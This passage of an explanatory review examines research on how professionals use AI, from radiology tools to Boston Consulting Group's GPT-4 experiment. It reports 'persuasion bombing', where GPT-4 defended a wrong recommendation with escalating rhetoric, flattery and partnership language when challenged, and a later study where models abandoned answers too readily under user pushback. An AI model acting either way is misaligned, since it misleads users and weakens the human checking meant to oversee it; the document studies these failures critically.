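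- **Usefulness:** Lung radiologists worried most about missing a nodule, and the tool helped them search. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant, and an unexplained mark did little to settle that. Bone age had seemed fairly easy before the AI arrived.
- **Time:** Breast radiologists saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each. Many regarded checking the AI as one more task.
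- **Evidence:** A CT scan gives a radiologist many ways to examine a suspicious area. A single X-ray of a hand gives very few.

This explanation differs from the one Lifshitz-Assaf gave in her NASA study, where she traced resistance to professional identity. It is also tentative, because there were only three departments and they differed in several ways, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. The tools may also have differed in quality. Breast radiologists may have been sensible to dismiss a tool that marked too much healthy tissue.

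But ignoring the tool may sometimes have been a mistake. One radiologist called a woman back because of a spot on her mammogram that the AI had not marked. A week later, a colleague looked at new images and judged the spot benign. The researchers saw this pattern fairly often, though only long-term follow-up could show whether the AI had been right.

The paper also questions the phrase "human in the loop", which describes an arrangement in which a person checks an AI system's output before it is used. It argues that this is close to automation if the person cannot relate the output to their own knowledge. That makes sense when people accept results without thinking, but it does not fit the breast and bone age departments well, because radiologists there mostly ignored the AI and made the decision themselves. Lifshitz-Assaf's later work on consultants and GPT-4 raised the same concern about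 whether people really check AI output.

Software already existed that could highlight which parts of a hand X-ray had most influenced the bone age result, but Urbanside had not installed it. The authors expected such explanations to make results easier to check, although doctors would still need the time and motivation to do it. *Unlocking the black box*, a study based on 28 interviews and observations with clinicians in Norway and Egypt, supports the idea that explanations help with checking. Clinicians there also questioned opaque AI results, and did so more when the system provided explanations.

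### What has happened since

Both radiology papers describe one well-funded hospital in 2019, whose AI tools could not learn after regulators approved them. Neither measures whether patients did better or worse. They are good evidence of how doctors and managers dealt with those tools, but they cannot establish how useful medical AI is today.

The point about labels has lasted better than the findings about particular tools. For *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, Högberg interviewed and observed medical AI developers and found that they, too, treat the basis of their ground truth as a problem. Machine-learning researchers took up the issue in 2026 in *Position*, which argues that people construct every ground truth and that developers should discuss the choices involved.

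Much stronger evidence about patients now exists for breast screening. Gommers and colleagues reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026). Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI had also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 ecancer report.

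The trial addresses the main objection to the accuracy scores at Urbanside because it counted cancers that doctors found later as well as those found at screening. Its result therefore does not depend on whether the AI agreed with an expert's reading of an image. One Urbanside manager had said that a fair test of breast cancer diagnosis needed at least a year of follow-up. The trial also shows that the breast radiologists' low opinion of their tool in 2019 is a poor guide to what AI can do in screening now.

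The trial does not show how the Swedish radiologists reached their decisions. They may have questioned the AI's results carefully, as the lung radiologists did, or simply followed them. The hospitals must also have organised the work differently, since at Urbanside the AI came after a full reading and could only add to it. The trial therefore does not establish whether doctors need to question an AI tool to benefit from it. It also cannot settle the argument about labels for tasks such as bone age, where no biopsy or later diagnosis can show who was right.

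## Consultants and GPT-4: the experiment and what followed

The AI tools in the radiology study marked an image or gave a number without reasons, whereas GPT-4 can write a page of reasons on request. In 2023 Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consulting firm, had several hundred of its consultants try GPT-4 on realistic tasks, while colleagues did the same tasks without AI. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues published the final results as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026. A working paper had been circulating since September 2023.

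Lifshitz-Assaf is the fourth of nine authors. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Dell'Acqua and Lakhani set up the collaboration, designed the experiment, and led the analysis and writing. Lifshitz-Assaf and Kellogg led the qualitative component and contributed to the framing. All nine had some part in the design. The later papers on how consultants used GPT-4 are therefore closer to her own work than the experiment's main quantitative results, which are mainly the work of others.

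### Two tasks and three groups

The 758 participants were about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level. They were early in their careers, and roughly half had been with the firm for a year or less. Everyone first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and short training in writing prompts. Good work could earn a favourable report to a consultant's supervisor, and the bottom 5% lost a recognition that counted towards their bonus.

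About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They answered 18 questions, which involved listing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. The other 373 used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to tell a fictional company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had tested this case beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the materials.

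| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: share of questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand: persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

### Where GPT-4 helped

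On the shoe task, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the questions, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders rated about 32% higher. The 40% quality figure in many summaries comes from the 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues.

All the graders found that GPT-4 improved the quality of the consultants' answers, but the size of the gain depends on who did the grading. When GPT-4 graded the answers, the gain was only 17% to 19%, partly because it gave the consultants who had worked without AI higher marks than the main graders, who were MBA students, did. The researchers also recruited design students with footwear experience, whom they call shoe design experts. These graders rated individual shoe ideas 12% to 14% more creative when consultants had used AI, but across all 18 questions they put the gain at 36% to 39%.

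Weaker consultants seemed to gain the most. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), people in the bottom half on the first task improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%. These figures probably exaggerate the difference. They compare the same people's scores on two tasks, and some who scored badly on the first were having a bad hour and would have done better on the second anyway.

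### The case that GPT-4 got wrong

On the brand case, access to GPT-4 made consultants faster but less likely to be right, by about 19 percentage points on average. The group trained in prompting did worst, although the difference between the two AI groups was significant only at the 10% level and may be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training in prompting is harmful, but the training clearly did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

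AI also made the recommendations more persuasive, even when they were wrong. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each one for clarity and argument, and consultants with GPT-4 scored higher whether or not they had picked the right brand. Only about 20 people without AI got the case wrong, so the comparison among wrong answers is based on a small group. Still, the finding is awkward for managers, who often have to judge a recommendation by how well it is argued.

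Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the pattern a jagged technological frontier, the uneven line between tasks where AI improves people's work and similar-looking tasks where AI makes it worse. The consultants had no obvious way to tell which side of the line a task was on. But the researchers studied only one task outside the frontier, and they had designed it to be there. The experiment shows that such tasks exist and that skilled people can fail to notice them, but it does not measure how common they are in a consultant's work. The researchers acknowledge this limit and the participants' lack of experience, since senior managers might have caught the error more often. They registered their plans in advance, but those plans did not include the idea of a jagged frontier.

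### Is the frontier still jagged?

The experiment used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and models have become much better since then. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that a task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. The brand case is therefore a poor guide to what current AI can do.

The idea of jaggedness has lasted. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, spoke in 2025 of "artificial jagged intelligence", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has told users to look out for "jagged edges". Both were talking about what models can do by themselves, whereas the experiment measured how well people performed with a model's help. A model's mistake hurts that performance only if people follow it.

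Karpathy later suggested a reason for the unevenness, in a review of 2025 that Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote. Developers train models by rewarding answers that software can check, and the models improve sharply on tasks close to the ones they are trained on this way. If he is right, a model can do one task very well and a similar one badly, so users cannot be sure from the first how it will do on the second. The consultants had the same difficulty.

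### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

The averages show little about how individual consultants used GPT-4. The company's platform had recorded every prompt and reply, and the researchers interviewed consultants afterwards. Randazzo, Lifshitz-Assaf, Kellogg and others on the team used this material to study 244 consultants working on the brand case, the same number as in the two AI groups combined. They found that the consultants worked in three ways. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), which Lifshitz-Assaf co-wrote, describes these ways of working for business readers.

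Cyborgs, 60% of the consultants, worked with GPT-4 at every stage. They broke the case into steps, gave the model a persona, asked it to check its work and challenged answers they disagreed with. Centaurs, 14%, decided for themselves what to do and how to do it, and asked GPT-4 for help with particular points. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one centaur who asked how to calculate an industry's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators, 27%, put all the material into one or two prompts. Of these, 44% accepted the output unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits.

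Centaurs were the most accurate of the three groups. They and the cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive memos, while the self-automators' memos were less persuasive. Candelon and colleagues recommend working like a centaur for high-stakes decisions where accuracy matters most. But the consultants chose their own way of working, and those who could already see how to solve the case had less need to rely on GPT-4. The centaurs may therefore have been more accurate because they were more skilled at the case, not because of how they worked. There were also only about 34 centaurs. To find out whether the method itself helps, researchers would have to assign people to it at random.

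Candelon and colleagues stress that all the consultants had the same tool and weren't given different instructions about how to work with it. That seems inconsistent with the experiment's design, since about half of the people who had GPT-4 for the brand case also got training in prompting. The training included strategies for using the model and may have encouraged some people to work like cyborgs.

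The researchers also claim that centaurs deepened their knowledge of business, cyborgs learned how to work with AI, and self-automators learned neither. Companies might therefore lose expertise if too many employees hand over their work to AI. This is a reasonable worry, but the consultants with GPT-4 spent only about half an hour on the case, which is too little time to gain or lose much expertise. The study documents their habits during the task, and any claim about how those habits would affect them over several years is a prediction.

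Lifshitz-Assaf thinks 27% is probably an underestimate for other workplaces because, as she told Walsh in *3 ways to use AI*, the consultants were diligent and knew that researchers were watching them. She said the team chose the name "self-automators" as a warning, because people who work this way may in time automate their own jobs. When Walsh asked what to automate, she said to consider first how critical the task is. She would warn against automating advice to a chief executive, but saw little problem with automating repetitive, low-risk work.

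### Persuasion bombing

Some consultants questioned GPT-4's answer, as managers usually advise. In a working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Lifshitz-Assaf and four colleagues found that GPT-4 mostly kept its original recommendation and produced increasingly forceful arguments for it. They call this "persuasion bombing".

Accounts of the study give different numbers of consultants. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244, while Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* gives 72 who tried to validate GPT-4's output. Most likely 244 people had access to GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* reports 132 attempts, slightly under two per challenger. Walsh also mentions 4,339 prompts, which surely came from all 244 people, since 72 consultants would have had to write about 60 each in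 half an hour. If this reading is right, fewer than a third of the consultants challenged GPT-4 in the chat.

Walsh describes three stages. At first GPT-4 added statistics and other information to support its answer. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, praised the consultant and promised more effort, but kept the same conclusion. After more questions it used a wider mix of tactics. The researchers sorted these into the three classical rhetorical appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. For example, GPT-4 would apologise for an error but present it as minor, or write "we" as though it and the consultant were partners.

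The categories are very broad. Showing a calculation counts as an appeal to credibility, and comparing figures counts as an appeal to logic. A model that checked its answer properly and explained why it was right would do both. The replies were a problem because the recommendation was wrong, and the researchers chose the case for that reason, so they cannot say much about whether GPT-4 defends correct answers in the same way. They also did not randomly assign people to challenge the model, so they cannot show how many consultants would have got the case right if GPT-4 had replied more neutrally. Candelon and colleagues say only that GPT-4's defence of a wrong answer "sometimes" convinced cyborgs.

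Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, criticises the study for using a 2023 model and a dated theory of rhetoric. He also doubts that the case had a correct answer, and says that a student might defend an analysis against a professor in much the same way. His point about the model's age is much stronger than his doubt about the answer, which is his weakest. BCG's own professionals helped design the case, and 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the intended recommendation, so people could evidently find it in the materials.

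Nobody seems to have repeated the study with a current model, and the closest later evidence points the other way. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, by disputing their answers. All but one were more likely to accept the opposing argument when a user made it in conversation than when they judged the two sides neutrally. They also changed their answers more often when the user gave reasons, even bad ones. One style of casual challenge succeeded 84.5% of the time on average.

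These models had the opposite fault: they changed their answers too easily when challenged. The type of challenge may explain part of the difference. Users in the later study offered a counterargument that the model could adopt, while many of the consultants only asked for clarification or justification, which invites a defence. The studies also used different models and tasks. Either way, a model's reply to a challenge is poor evidence of whether its first answer was right. Both studies support this conclusion, which is more modest than the one in the persuasion paper.

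### Is the human in the loop "compromised"?

Lifshitz-Assaf draws a much stronger conclusion, telling Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." Many companies rely mainly on a person checking AI output as their safeguard. She argued that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness", which conflicts with the independent judgement a checker needs.

Her evidence does not support such a general statement. It comes from one model, one case and, probably, 72 people who checked the model's answers by asking the model itself. Lung radiologists in her earlier study could check an AI result against the scan, and the consultants could have gone back to the spreadsheet and the interviews. Many of them presumably did, because about 65% of those with GPT-4 recommended the right brand even though the researchers had chosen the case to mislead the model. Her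 claim about design is also a claim about OpenAI's aims, which cannot be established from chat logs.

A narrower version of her argument is convincing. A company cannot assume that its output is safe just because an employee was involved, since the employee may have pasted it in unread or asked the model whether it was sure. She and her co-authors had put it more cautiously in January 2026, when they called the usual advice to keep humans in the loop "dangerously incomplete".

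Their practical suggestions also fit the narrower version. According to Walsh, they advise people to check facts outside the chat and ask for neutral answers. They want companies to run separate "judge agents", AI systems that criticise other systems' output. This could help, but a judge built on a similar model may make the same mistakes, and the consultant study did not test one.

### Why juniors may be poor teachers

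In *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI*, Kellogg, Lifshitz-Assaf and colleagues (2024) disagreed with the view, often held by companies, that younger employees will teach their seniors about new technology. Earlier research had supported this view, because juniors experiment more in their daily work and have less invested in the old methods. The researchers interviewed 78 junior consultants in July and August 2023, soon after the experiment, and asked them how to deal with the risks of using GPT-4 at work.

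The juniors' suggestions often rested on a shallow understanding of what the technology could do. They also tended to recommend changing people's routines when changing the AI system might have worked better. A typical example would be a rule that a colleague must read every AI-written memo. And they tended to think about single projects instead of the whole company or its AI suppliers.

The interviews took place less than a year after ChatGPT came out, when almost everyone was a beginner. The researchers did not interview senior consultants, whose advice might have been worse. The study is a good reason not to leave AI training to the youngest employees, but it does not show that senior employees would give better advice.

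### Research and commercial staff at Procter & Gamble

Lifshitz-Assaf also co-wrote *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a paper on a field experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The researchers randomly assigned them to develop product ideas with or without AI, either alone or in pairs of one person from research and one from the commercial side. Without AI, research staff working alone proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared, and people working alone did about as well as pairs without AI. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes this as "breaking down silos". AI made the two groups' proposals more alike, but it is less clear whether it weakened the knowledge boundary between them, because that depends on whether each side takes the other's ideas seriously. A researcher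 who can get commercial ideas from AI may have less reason to ask a commercial colleague, whereas NASA's solution seekers had to accept ideas from other people.
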